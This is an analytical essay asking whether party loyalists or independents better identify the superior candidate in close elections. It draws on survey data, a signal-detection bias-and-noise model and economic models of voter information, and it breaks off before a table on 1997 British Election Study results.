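# Partisans and Independents as Judges of Candidates: Can Engagement Outweigh Bias When the Choice Is Close?

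## The claim and what it means

A partisan is a voter who identifies with one political party and wants it to win. An independent identifies with no party. Survey researchers have compared the two since the 1950s and have repeatedly found that partisans know more about politics but interpret what they know in their own side's favor. Their knowledge should make them more likely than independents to pick the better of two candidates, while their bias should make them less likely to. A voter's accuracy is the probability that he or she picks the better candidate. When one candidate is far better, almost anyone can tell. The dispute is about close choices, where extra knowledge might help a lot but even a small bias might do a lot of harm.

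Popular opinion has long favoured independents, who supposedly judge each candidate on merit, over partisans, who supposedly vote as their party directs. In *The Moral Distinctiveness of ‘Party ID’*, the Harvard political theorist Nancy Rosenblum traces the American version of this view to the Progressives, early twentieth-century reformers who thought that party machines seduced or bought their followers and that the independent was a free agent. The view outlasted the machines, and in 2014 Washington Monthly's *Centrists Know Less About Public Policy Than Partisans* criticised pundits who still praised the pragmatic centre. It cited the political scientist Lynn Vavreck's finding that voters who pick candidates on merit know less than voters who follow a party.

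### Rosenblum against Lindsey

Rosenblum's essay opened a 2009 debate in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. She argued that the flattering portrait does not fit actual independents, and that those with no leaning at all are "the least interested in politics, the most politically ignorant, the lightest voters". In her account, partisans spend more time on politics and their attachment to a party gives them something to connect new information to, whereas independents' considerations tend to be ad hoc. *Undecided or Ignorant* (2008) supports her at least on knowledge. It reports that pure independents correctly answered an average of 9.5 of 31 basic questions in the 2000 National Election Study, compared with 15.4 for strong Democrats and 18.7 for strong Republicans.

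For most of her essay, though, she values partisans because they act with others, try to win over a majority, offer an account of what the whole country needs, and accept both compromise and defeat. An independent who chose the better candidate every time would still lack those merits in her view. Only her remarks on knowledge and attention bear on how accurately partisans judge candidates.

Brink Lindsey, then the Cato Institute's vice president for research, conceded those remarks but denied that they helped her. Partisans do have more information, he replied, but party loyalty introduces many errors into it and then keeps partisans from questioning them. He cited a March 2006 poll in which nearly 30 percent of Republicans believed that the American military had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and a May 2007 poll in which some 35 percent of Democrats said that President Bush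 had known of the September 11 attacks in advance. He added that people's beliefs about what gun control achieves predict their beliefs about the human role in climate change, although the two questions are unrelated. He inferred that people choose a side first and then adopt its beliefs about the world.

The polls are weaker evidence than they look because Lindsey gave no figures for independents on either question. His numbers show that many partisans believe false things, but not whether independents believe fewer. Rosenblum made a similar point in her rejoinder. She argued that what matters is whether partisans do worse than other people, and she read the empirical studies as finding that they do better on every count. She also relied on *Partisan Hearts and Minds*, in which the political scientists Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler found that Democrats and Republicans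 ordinarily move in the same direction when news arrives. James Fishkin of Stanford, another participant, took nearly the opposite lesson from the same book. He pointed out that party attachment resembles church membership, because most people are born into it and few leave, and that it makes their votes predictable but not thoughtful.

Henry Farrell of George Washington University thought the trouble came from ideology, and that parties, which Lindsey blamed, were only one carrier of it. Libertarians mostly have no party, yet they too hold bundles of convenient beliefs, and so do the Washington commentators who pride themselves on standing between the parties. Lindsey agreed entirely but kept his verdict, arguing that parties exist to win power and so have every reason to seek uncritical support. Farrell's point deserves more weight than it got. If bias comes with having political convictions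 of any sort, many independents may escape it only by having few convictions, and perhaps by paying little attention.

By the end of the exchange, nobody disputed that partisans tend to know more or that they are biased, but nobody had measured which effect is larger.

### The argument in four premises

Anyone who argues that partisans judge candidates better than independents do has to claim that partisans' knowledge outweighs their bias. The argument has no standard statement, so the reconstruction below combines parts from different writers.

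1. Caring about the result of an election makes people learn about the candidates.
2. Partisans therefore meet many sources. A good number are slanted, meaning that they report in favour of one side more often than the facts warrant, but a slanted source can still inform.
3. Telling two nearly equal candidates apart takes a great deal of evidence.
4. The evidence that partisans gain improves their judgement more than their bias damages it.

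If all four hold, then partisans pick the better of two close candidates more often than independents do.

The link between caring and learning comes from Rosenblum and is the least controversial part of the claim. "Caring" can refer to a voter's lean, which is how strongly they already favour one side, or to their stakes, which are how much they care about choosing rightly. Passionate partisans often have both a strong lean and high stakes, but only the stakes give them a reason to look for evidence that might change their vote.

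The rationality blogs contain only parts of the argument. *How To Vote*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, advises people who know an average amount or less to stay home or copy a better-informed associate. This advice is consistent with the argument because it ranks voters by what they know, but it does not address whether it is safe to copy a passionate associate.

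An essay in another issue of Cato Unbound gives reason to doubt the premise about sources. It compares people who follow politics closely to sports fans, saying that they talk mainly with people who agree with them and follow like-minded media, whereas someone seeking the truth would look for able opponents. If that is right, a partisan who has read nine articles may learn little from a tenth.

Simple statistics support the claim about close comparisons. Detecting that a coin is weighted takes no more than a dozen tosses if it lands heads 90% of the time, but thousands if it lands heads 51% of the time. However, a bias toward one's own party that is too weak to hide a large difference between candidates can easily reverse a small one. Close choices therefore favour well-informed voters but also make bias more harmful, so the whole argument depends on the claim that the added evidence outweighs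 the added bias.

Much of that bias is called motivated reasoning, which means seeking, weighing or remembering evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one wants to reach. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2014) describes the partisan form, in which people interpret information in light of their party commitment and may back a policy they would oppose if their party had not endorsed it. Experimenters look for it by showing people evidence of similar quality and varying which side the results support. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments of this kind.

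Some partisan errors are honest mistakes. The experiment in *Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advice-taking* found that people took less advice from supporters of the other party, even when the stakes were raised substantially. The Democrats in the study sincerely but wrongly believed that fellow Democrats were better at the task. Better information can correct an honest mistake, but someone reasoning toward a conclusion they want may use each new fact to support it.

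### Three meanings of "better candidate"

Whether partisans choose well depends on the standard used to judge them, and writers use at least three, often without saying which.

One standard is fit, meaning that the better candidate is the one closer to the voter's own priorities. Political scientists call a vote correct when the voter chooses the candidate he or she would have chosen with full information. The literary scholar Stanley Fish had fit in mind in a 2008 column against independent voters, which the blog post *Swimming with Stanley Fish, Public Intellectual* quotes and disputes. Fish thought it foolish to vote for the person over the party, because voters can tell from the party label what sort of appointments a candidate will make and where he or she will stand on regulation, immigration or Iran. By this standard, a partisan can choose well while knowing little beyond the label.

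Even so, some evidence on fit counts against partisans. Stephen Jessee found that in the 2004 presidential election, independents, including less sophisticated ones, voted for the candidate closer to their policy views with essentially no bias, while party loyalty pulled equally sophisticated partisans away from that choice. Jessee's comparison holds sophistication constant, which is the right way to isolate bias. But this also sets aside partisans' advantage in knowledge, on which the four-premise argument depends, so the finding does not settle the matter.

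A different standard is valence, political scientists' term for qualities that nearly all voters want in a candidate, such as competence and honesty. *Vote Qualifications, Not Issues*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges voters to judge candidates by intelligence, rationality, integrity and the ability to judge character. It argues that voters without inside knowledge should not expect to do better than chance on a truly contentious issue, and that most of a politician's work doesn't involve such issues. The blogger who argued against Fish, though a strong Democrat, held that a president's personal qualities matter more than party. Part of their disagreement arose because he was discussing valence while Fish was discussing fit.

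The remaining standard is the public interest, by which the better candidate is the one whose victory would be better for everyone. This standard is the hardest to measure, and some doubt that a public interest exists. Farrell suggested in the 2009 debate that people with clashing values may have no identifiable public interest. Rosenblum noticed that the charge that partisans neglect the public interest is also ambiguous. It could mean that they are selfish, that they cannot take an impartial view, or that they try in good faith and get the answer wrong. The last is a failure of accuracy, whereas selfishness is a failure of motive that more evidence would not correct.

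Success on one standard implies little about the others. Suppose an honest candidate of one party runs against a corrupt candidate of the other, and the electorate is split equally between partisans who all vote for their own party. Every voter may have chosen correctly by fit, but exactly half chose the more honest candidate, the same share we would expect if they had tossed coins. That share would be the same however much they had read. Two opposed partisans can both be right about which candidate suits them, but not about which is more honest or whose victory would be better for the country.

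### Partisans, leaners and pure independents

The comparison also depends on who counts as an independent. The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey series, has sorted voters in much the same way since 1952. Interviewers ask people whether they usually think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. They then ask those who name a party whether they are strong or not very strong supporters, and ask the rest which party they feel closer to. Leaners are people who first call themselves independent but then say they feel closer to one party, while pure independents still name neither.

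Recent American surveys agree fairly well on the proportions of partisans and independents. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* uses responses from 5,511 adults, collected between January and June 2026. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) is based on more than 13,000 interviews in 2025. *More voters say they're independent* (2026), a news report from the radio station WCBM, gives the ANES figures for 2024.

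| Share, in percent | Pew Research Center, 2026 | Gallup, 2025 | ANES, 2024, from WCBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisans | 57 | 54 | 65.5 |
| Leaners | 34 | 35 | 27.7 |
| Pure independents | 10 (includes refusals) | 10 | 6.7 |

The counts vary by survey. Gallup asks people how they see themselves "as of today" (*Quarterly Party Affiliation*, 2025), which probably catches passing moods that the ANES word "usually" filters out. YouGov, reporting on the Cooperative Election Study, puts the share of Americans who reject any tie to a party at about 20 percent, up from just over 10 percent two decades earlier. Pure independents made up 11 percent of the public in 2008 but, because fewer of them turned out, only 7 percent of voters, according to the Center for Politics at the University of Virginia.

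Leaners make up more than three quarters of self-described independents in both the Pew and the Gallup figures, so an average for "independents" is mostly an average for leaners, who resemble partisans. The Center for Politics reports that in 2008, 76 percent of Democratic leaners supported a government-sponsored universal health insurance plan, against 74 percent of regular Democrats, and that Democratic and Republican leaners both voted overwhelmingly for their side's candidates. Their motives differ somewhat from those of partisans. Shepard (2026), in *Why Americans Identify as Republicans and Democrats*, found in a survey of 9,750 adults that leaners act more from opposition to the other party's policies than from support for those of the party they lean toward. But opposition to a party can bias a judgement as much as support can. A study should therefore compare partisans with pure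 independents, because comparing them with everyone who claims independence largely compares partisans with other partisans and will understate any difference.

Even pure independents are a mixed group. In *Misidentified Independents*, McWagner and Much looked at people who chose "independent" in both questions and then rated their feelings toward each party separately. About half felt warmer toward one party in the 2020 ANES, as did 72 percent in a larger survey from 2022 and 2023. Researchers who treat pure independents as unbiased are therefore wrong about many of them.

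People also call independents "detached", which can mean impartial or merely uninterested. The philosopher Jason Brennan distinguishes the two with nicknames for types of citizens, which appear in Emotion Researcher's *Politics Makes Us Mean and Dumb*. Hobbits know and care little about politics. Hooligans follow it as fans follow a team. Vulcans follow it closely without being loyal to a side. People who praise independent voters usually describe Vulcans, but the surveys suggest that most pure independents are closer to Hobbits.

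Uninterested voters do not necessarily vote at random. *Independents Are Not a "Confused Horde"* (Sides, 2011) found that income growth and military deaths together explained 70 percent of the variation in how pure independents voted across presidential elections, and that these voters responded to the economy and war much more than partisans did. This counts in their favour, but it describes the group's total vote, in which many individual mistakes can cancel out.

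The four-premise argument compares partisans with actual independents, including those with hidden partisan leanings. It does not support the claim that a partisan would judge candidates better than a Vulcan, who has the knowledge without the bias. Brennan estimates that hardly anyone is a Vulcan.

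## How much bias can better information outweigh?

Whether a partisan's knowledge outweighs her bias depends on the size of each, and a small model shows how the two trade off. Suppose she must choose between her own party's candidate and an opponent. One of them is better by an amount δ, the quality gap, and before she looks at any evidence either is equally likely to be the better one. She cannot observe the gap, so she forms an estimate of it:

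estimate = true gap + bias + noise

The true gap is +δ if her party's candidate is better and −δ if the opponent is. Her bias, b, is a constant push toward her own side. Noise is random, normally distributed error that can favor either candidate, and its standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of an error. She votes for her own party if the estimate is above zero. An independent follows the same rule but has no bias and, because she knows less, a larger σ.

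If each piece of evidence is independent and equally informative, four times as much evidence halves the noise, σ, and sixteen times as much cuts it to a quarter. In this model, more evidence does not change the bias, b.

When her own candidate is better, the estimate centres on δ + b, and she goes wrong only if noise drags it below zero. When the opponent is better, the estimate centres on −δ + b, and she is right only if it ends up below zero. Her accuracy is the average of the two cases:

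accuracy = ½ [Φ((δ + b)/σ) + Φ((δ − b)/σ)]

Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so Φ(0) is 0.5. Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Without bias, the formula reduces to Φ(δ/σ), so only the size of the gap relative to the noise matters. Bias helps the partisan when her side deserves to win, but it always hurts her more when her side doesn't.

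Psychologists have used this arithmetic, which they call signal detection theory, since the 1950s to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* presents it as a general account of decisions made on noisy evidence. Its main use is to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers. The article illustrates this with two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly identifies 84% of both the old and the new faces. The other correctly identifies 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones, an average of 74%. Their memories are equally good, but the second person is too ready to answer "old". A partisan whose bias and noise both equal the quality gap is in the same position as the second person, and her bias lowers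 her accuracy by the same ten percentage points.

Bias can also exactly cancel an advantage. In *Sensitivity and Bias*, Georgeson imagines doctors and a machine that both classify 80% of X-rays correctly. The machine is better at distinguishing tumours from healthy tissue, and the doctors would need about twice as much evidence to match it, but it reports tumours too readily. The scores alone don't show the machine's greater sensitivity or its bias.

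### The condition for close contests

To see what happens when the gap is small, hold the partisan's random error fixed and ask how she would vote in each case. The error may favour her party so much that she would vote for it even if it had the worse candidate, or hurt it so much that she would vote against it even if it had the better one. Either way she is right half the time. If the error falls between those extremes, her vote follows the truth. Therefore:

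accuracy = ½ + ½ × (probability that her vote follows the truth)

Her vote follows the truth when the noise falls inside a window of width 2δ centred on −b. For a narrow window, that probability is roughly the width multiplied by the height of the bell curve at that point. The independent's window sits at the peak of the curve. Bias moves the partisan's window down the slope, but her curve is also narrower and therefore taller. Putting in the height of the curve gives:

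accuracy ≈ ½ + 0.4 × (δ/σ) × e^(−b²/2σ²)

Write σP for the partisan's noise and σI for the independent's. The partisan is more accurate if (1/σP) × e^(−b²/2σP²) is greater than 1/σI. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the condition:

b < σP √(2 ln(σI/σP))

The gap δ drops out because it multiplies both sides. Once a contest is close, narrowing the gap further moves both voters' accuracy toward 50% but does not change which voter is more accurate.

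Suppose the partisan has sixteen times the independent's evidence, so that σI = 4 and σP = 1. The condition then holds for a bias of up to about 1.67. The table gives each voter's accuracy when the partisan's bias is below and above that limit.

| Quality gap (δ) | Independent | Partisan, b = 1 | Partisan, b = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.621 | 0.530 |
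| 1 | 0.599 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.920 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The mildly biased partisan is more accurate than the independent at every gap between the candidates. The strongly biased partisan is less accurate until the gap reaches about 1.4, and then becomes far more accurate. More generally, if the partisan's judgments have less noise than the independent's, and bias and noise stay fixed as the gap widens, she is either more accurate at every gap or less accurate in close contests and more accurate once the gap passes a certain size.

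So a close choice gives a partisan no special advantage over an independent, although supporters of the claim often reason as if it did. They are right that close comparisons take more evidence, but bias also removes a larger share of the partisan's edge over a coin toss when the candidates are close. A bias of 2 removes 84% of that edge when the gap is 0.5 and only 2% when the gap is 4. The loss in percentage points is greatest at middling gaps, about 28 points at a gap of 1.5 compared with 16 at 0.5, but at 1.5 her better information is just enough to make up for it.

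The claim therefore requires partisans to be only mildly biased, or to search harder than independents when the race is close, which reduces the noise in their estimates when it matters. But searching harder can also make a partisan less accurate. With a bias of 2, a gap of 0.5 and σ = 2, she scores 0.560, slightly better than the independent. Her score falls to 0.530 if she gathers four times as much evidence, and to 0.501 if she quadruples it again. This is because noise sometimes pushes her estimate far enough to overcome her bias. With little noise, she backs her party almost every time, so she is right about as often as her party has the better candidate.

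In a close contest, a partisan's accuracy peaks when their noise equals their bias. Further reading reduces the noise below that level and makes them less accurate. No amount of evidence can therefore make a partisan as accurate as the independent if the partisan's bias exceeds about 61% of the independent's noise, which is 2.4 in this example.

The same bias also does less harm to someone who knows less. Many pure independents privately feel warmer toward one party, so assuming they have no bias favors them in the comparison with partisans. But in a close contest, a bias of 1 reduces the edge of a voter with σ = 4 by only about 3%, while it reduces the edge of the partisan with σ = 1 by about 39%. Accounting for independents' hidden leanings therefore does little to improve the partisan's relative standing.

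These limits depend on the bias, b, staying constant as partisans learn more. If learning also reduces b, more reading keeps helping, but if partisans use what they learn to defend their side, b grows and the condition becomes harder to meet.

### The size of bias and noise in real judgements

Researchers have measured both bias and random error, or noise, in people judging things other than candidates. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used probability forecasts of world events from a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Untrained individuals working alone tended to overrate the chance that the status quo would change, but this bias was only about half as large as their typical random error. The researchers estimated that removing all noise would cut the forecasters' error score by about half, and removing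 all bias would cut it by about a quarter. A training course meant to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

That is encouraging for the partisan, since it suggests that noise is often the larger problem. But the forecasters were rewarded for accuracy, and their shared bias concerned change in general, not a side they supported. The best forecasters, whom the organisers put into elite teams because of their record, also had the least noise and very little bias. Among voters, low noise and low bias seem not to go together. If Hannon (2022) is right that the most knowledgeable voters also tend to be the most partisan and biased, voters with a small σ often have a large b, and forecasters are a poor guide to them.

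Scientists who review grant applications are a closer parallel, because they often care which kind of work wins. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied reviewers at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. She found that they were better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

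Li's earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), estimates the effects of both bias and expertise. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To separate relatedness from quality, she compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence. Each additional permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Yet if the committees had treated related applicants as unrelated, losing the expertise along with the bias, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by two to three percent, measured by later publications and citations.

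Li shows that informed but biased judges can do slightly better than impartial ones. In her model, a reviewer recommends a project in his own field when its expected quality plus his personal benefit exceeds the value of the alternative. The committee knows this and discounts his advice. If his benefit is large enough, his recommendation carries no information, and the committee stops funding such projects. No committee discounts voters' judgement, and most voters know far less about candidates than reviewers know about their own field.

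Two studies of political judgement measure bias and discernment separately. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true. People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, a shift of 0.29 on a scale where their average ability to tell true from false was 1.19. They were not detectably better at telling true from false among those headlines. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports a similar test with politicians' statements. When a statement matched a participant's politics, belief rose by about 0.66, but discernment improved by only about 0.08.

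Sympathy for a side thus seems to add much more bias than insight into that side's claims. But neither result shows how partisans compare with independents. Sultan and colleagues left independents out. Also, a partisan's advantage is supposed to come from following politics for years, which a comparison between friendly and unfriendly headlines does not measure. The headline experiments do suggest that partisan bias can be modest compared with the difference between true and false headlines, though the difference between two nearly equal candidates may be much smaller.

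### When favouring a party is good judgement

So far, we have assumed that the two candidates are equally likely to be the better one. If a voter's own party offers the better candidate more than half the time, some of her bias is a reasonable prior, a belief she holds before looking at the evidence. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone who sees a vague shape on a foggy night. If he is expecting a friend, slight evidence is enough to conclude that someone is coming, but he should demand more on a road that few people use.

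Landy's formula for the best decision rule carries over to candidates. If p is the probability that her party has the better candidate, then:

ideal bias = σ² × ln(p/(1 − p)) / 2δ

If p is 0.6, the gap is 0.5 and her noise is 1, the ideal bias is about 0.4. This gives an accuracy of 0.705, compared with 0.691 for someone equally informed who ignores the party's record. Even the partisan with a bias of 2, far more than the record justifies, now scores 0.623, while the independent still scores 0.550. An independent this poorly informed would be right more often, 60% of the time, if she ignored the candidates and always voted for the stronger party.

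Partisans of both parties can have sound priors only if "better" means closer to the voter's own priorities. If the standard is the same for everyone, as with competence, a supporter of the other party with the same bias of 2 scores 0.438, worse than a coin toss. The average for the two partisans then returns to 0.530.

A party's record also may not carry over to close contests. A party may earn a good average from races in which its candidate is clearly superior. If quality gaps vary smoothly around an average that favours one party, the chance that this party has the better candidate approaches one half as the gap shrinks. A voter who knows that two candidates are nearly equal should then give the party label very little weight as a sign of which is better.

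The basic model holds bias constant, but the ideal bias under a sound prior shrinks as noise shrinks, so a voter who has read a great deal should rely on the party label less than one who has read little. A partisan whose bias stays the same no matter how much they read is not using the label as evidence. Even people who want to use prior odds well may misjudge them, since Landy notes that people set their threshold poorly when the odds are far from even.

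He also shows that the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An airport screener should search a suitcase on weak evidence, because missing a bomb is much worse than delaying a passenger. Similarly, a voter who thinks a bad president from the other party would do more harm than a bad one from her own might sensibly demand stronger evidence before voting for the other party's candidate. That lowers her accuracy, since accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but she need not be mistaken about the candidates.

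### Voting for the party by default

A partisan may also stay loyal without believing that her candidate is better. Yang (2024), in *Partisan Voting Under Uncertainty*, models voters who face Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty they cannot put probabilities on. All of them want the better candidate to win, and each receives a private hint about who that is, but they know only a range for how reliable the hints are. Each voter therefore holds a set of beliefs instead of one. If one candidate looks better under every belief in the set, she votes for that candidate. Otherwise she cannot compare the two. A partisan then votes for her party's candidate, while an independent may vote either way.

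Suppose, for simplicity, that a voter's evidence puts the opponent ahead by 0.5, but she thinks it could be off by 1 in either direction. The true gap could then be anything from 1.5 in the opponent's favour to 0.5 in her own party's. Because her party's candidate might still be better, she votes for her party. She will cross over only when the opponent leads by more than 1, exactly as if she had a bias of 1, and the more uncertain she is about her evidence, the larger that lead must be. Yet her estimate isn't slanted, and if someone asked her which candidate looked better, she could honestly name the opponent.

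In a large election, Yang finds, partisans rely entirely on this default. A vote changes the result only when the others are almost evenly split, so a strategic voter considers what she could infer from such a split. Suppose everyone follows their hints. If hints are more reliable when candidate A is better, A would usually win clearly in that case, so a near tie suggests that B is better. If hints are more reliable when B is better, a near tie suggests the opposite. The voter doesn't know which of these holds, and with millions of voters the inference from a near tie outweighs whatever she learned herself. Neither candidate is then better under every belief, so whenever votes depend on information at all, partisans on both sides vote for their own party regardless of their hints.

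In a large enough electorate, even the slightest uncertainty about how reliable information is leads a partisan to vote the party line. Better information does not change this unless it is perfect, because the problem is what she doesn't know about other people's information. If her vote alone decided the election, she could follow her evidence and vote for the other party's candidate. Letting people abstain weakens the result somewhat, but in elections expected to pick the right winner, a party's supporters still vote the party line if the other party's supporters make up at least a third of the electorate.

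In the bias and noise model, when each candidate is equally likely to be better, such a partisan has an accuracy of exactly one half however much she knows, because she never uses her knowledge to choose. Her behavior also differs from what economists call expressive voting, in which people vote for their party because they enjoy it and know that one vote will hardly matter. Yang points out that expressive voting should stay much the same whatever information is available, whereas falling back on the party depends on how uncertain voters are about that information.

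Few voters probably reason about near ties in this way, and Yang notes that the effect does not occur among naive voters, who do not reason like this. Voters may also follow a simpler habit, staying with their party unless the other candidate is clearly better. This habit would produce party-line votes mainly in close contests, where a researcher who looked only at the votes could easily mistake it for biased judgement.

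## Why partisans learn more, and when they stop

A partisan can judge close candidates better than an independent only if her estimates contain less noise, which requires her to have gathered more evidence. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most people have no good reason to gather it. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who studies the candidates for weeks will almost certainly get the same government as one who doesn't. Economists call the decision to stay uninformed for this reason "rational ignorance."

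Suppose electing the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the result. Knowing for certain which candidate is better would then be worth at most a tenth of a cent to her.

The knowledge is worth more to her if she cares about other people. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, and she values a stranger's dollar at one cent of her own. The knowledge could then be worth up to $300 to her, enough to justify several evenings of reading. Passionate partisans often believe that the country has this much at stake, so intense concern could by itself give them a reason to learn.

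### Enjoyment and standing among friends

Other rewards don't depend on deciding the election. Marshall (2017), in *Signaling Sophistication*, lists several that researchers have proposed. People may find politics entertaining, feel a duty to stay informed, need the information at work, or pick it up from the people around them.

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, explains much political learning by comparing partisans to sports fans. Fans memorise statistics and follow every transfer even though nothing they know will affect a match. They do it because they enjoy it, especially when the news is good for their team. *How Political Fans are Like Sports Fans*, his post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, repeats an example from Slate. In 1951, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a football game between their teams and noted the fouls. The Princeton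 students saw Dartmouth's players commit fouls that deserved penalties, while the Dartmouth students were sure that the referees had missed offences by Princeton.

Somin's comparison explains how people can learn a lot about politics without trying to find out which candidate is better. What they learn may still be useful. Someone who knows every player's record is probably a better judge of two teams she doesn't support than someone who has never watched a game. But a fan reads what she enjoys, and may know much more about the other side's failures than about her own side's.

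Friends can also give people a reason to learn about politics. Marshall recruited students at an elite university in Mexico City before the 2015 legislative elections and told all of them to expect a quiz about the campaign. He told about half that three of their friends would receive their results. Telling them this made no difference to the average score among the 539 students in the final sample. But it raised scores by about 0.6 of a question out of ten among students who had missed at least one of three basic questions at the start, mainly if their friends were interested in politics. Students who had answered all three correctly gained nothing, although Marshall's theory predicts that they would study harder to stay ahead. Concern for their reputation seems to have led the weaker students to learn enough to reach a respectable level, but not more.

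In national surveys, Marshall also found that Mexicans with politically engaged friends and family knew more about current politics just before local elections, when the subject comes up more often. Partisans who spend time with other partisans probably feel the same pressure to stay informed. Someone whose friends never discuss politics may stay uninformed simply because that pressure is missing.

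People can also leave the work to others when they know those around them are well informed. In *The Concreteness of Social Knowledge and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, Ou and Tyson ran elections with five participants and two votes cast by a computer. They told about 70% of the participants which option was better for everyone. When those participants also learned how many others knew, they were willing to pay less to have their own votes counted, and the chance that the group chose the better option fell by 12 percentage points. Because participants received their knowledge free, the experiment concerned the effort of voting rather than learning, but Downs expected people to neglect learning for much the same reason.

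### What evidence is worth to someone who already leans

A voter can enjoy learning about candidates, or gain social standing from it, even when what she learns will never affect her choice. If she wants to choose the right candidate, evidence is useful only to the extent that it might change her vote, and that depends on how strongly she already favors one candidate.

Suppose a partisan estimates that her party's candidate is better by m. New evidence will move this estimate up or down by an amount she can't predict. The movement must average zero, because if she expected the evidence to favour one side, she should already have shifted her estimate toward that side. The movement follows a bell curve, and its typical size is the curve's standard deviation, τ (tau).

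If she votes now, she votes for her own party. If she looks at the evidence first, she will switch only if her new estimate falls below zero. Evidence that leaves her vote unchanged gains her nothing, however interesting it is. Evidence that moves her estimate to −0.5 makes her switch and saves her from a mistake of size 0.5. The value of looking is the average of these savings, counting zero whenever she doesn't switch, multiplied by her stakes, s:

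value of information = s × [τφ(m/τ) − |m|Φ(−|m|/τ)]

φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point, Φ is the share of the curve below that point, as before, and |m| is the size of her lean, whichever side it favours. Her stakes combine how much she cares about the winner's quality with the chance that her vote decides the election, which is why Downs thought them so small.

With τ = 1, the bracket is 0.399 for an undecided voter (m = 0), 0.083 for a voter with m = 1 and 0.008 for one with m = 2. The voter with m = 1 has a 16% chance of changing her mind, and the voter with m = 2 has a 2% chance. Even when one of them switches, she has usually found the opponent only slightly better, so she avoids only a small mistake. A voter with m = 1 therefore needs about 5 times the stakes to have as much reason to learn as an undecided voter, and a voter with m = 2 needs about 47 times.

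A passionate partisan who cares ten times as much as an independent more than makes up for a lean of 1, but comes nowhere near making up for a lean of 2. If people with very strong leans still follow the news every day, they probably do so for enjoyment, duty or company, or because they are less certain than they sound.

### Why the undecided may not search hardest

The formula assumes that everyone will vote. Larcinese (2009), in *Information Acquisition, Ideology and Turnout*, models voters who can stay at home to avoid the effort of voting. They know how good the incumbent is and can spend time and money finding out about the challenger. They all want the same things from a government but start with different beliefs about whether the challenger would deliver them.

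In this model, the undecided have less reason to learn. Someone who expects the candidates to be much alike will stay at home unless she discovers a large difference between them. A strong partisan will vote anyway and doesn't expect any news to change that. The person with the most to gain from information is nearly indifferent between voting and staying at home, because almost any news will determine whether she votes.

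The formula above can include this choice. Casting a vote changes the margin by one, half as much as switching a vote from one candidate to the other, so assume that it has half the effect. Assume also that a lean of 1 is just enough to make voting worth the trouble. With τ and s both equal to 1, the value of information is then:

| Lean (m) | If voting costs nothing | If voting has a cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
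| 0 | 0.399 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

When voting takes effort, a mild partisan has more than twice as much reason to learn as an undecided voter. A voter with a lean of 2 has half as much. One benefit of learning is that she may find the candidates too similar to be worth a trip to the polls.

In *Abstention, ideology and information acquisition*, Oliveros (2012) gives each voter separate levels of lean (ideology) and stakes (intensity). Voting is free in his model, but people may abstain, and they can buy more accurate information at a rising price. Strong supporters of either candidate buy none, because information that could change their vote would cost more than they are willing to pay. Weak supporters buy some, then vote for their favourite if the news is good and abstain if it is bad.

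How much voters near the centre learn depends on how much they care. Those who care little learn nothing and abstain, so as not to cancel the vote of someone better informed, while those who care a great deal may learn more than anyone else. Among people who care little, knowledge therefore rises and falls twice between one political extreme and the other, with none in the middle. Among those who care a great deal, it may peak in the middle. Two voters with nearly the same views can also learn very different amounts. A voter who plans to abstain when the evidence is unwelcome has less use for it, and so learns less, than one who plans to vote for whichever candidate it favours.

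So learning doesn't rise steadily with partisanship in either model, and the strongest partisans have little reason to learn if they only want to choose the right candidate. Oliveros also shows that as the electorate grows, the amount of information each voter acquires shrinks toward zero, as Downs would expect. In Oliveros's model, a voter's stakes don't depend on how many people vote. But the stakes grow with the population for someone who cares about every citizen, so that person could still have reason to learn in a country of millions.

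### What British voters knew in 1997

Larcinese tested his model on 3,199 participants in the 1997 British Election Study. He gave them a point for each candidate in their constituency they could name, up to six, and 0.66 of a point for each correct answer about seven true-or-false statements on British politics. One statement was that the country's electoral system is based on proportional representation. He gave less credit for these answers because people could guess them. The average score was 4.3 out of a possible 10.6.

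He then used ordinary least squares regression to estimate how knowledge varied with party attachment among people of similar education, age, sex and other circumstances. The table shows how many more points each group scored than people who felt close to no party. The second column covers only constituencies where Labour and the Conservatives were the main contenders, which match his two-party model more closely.

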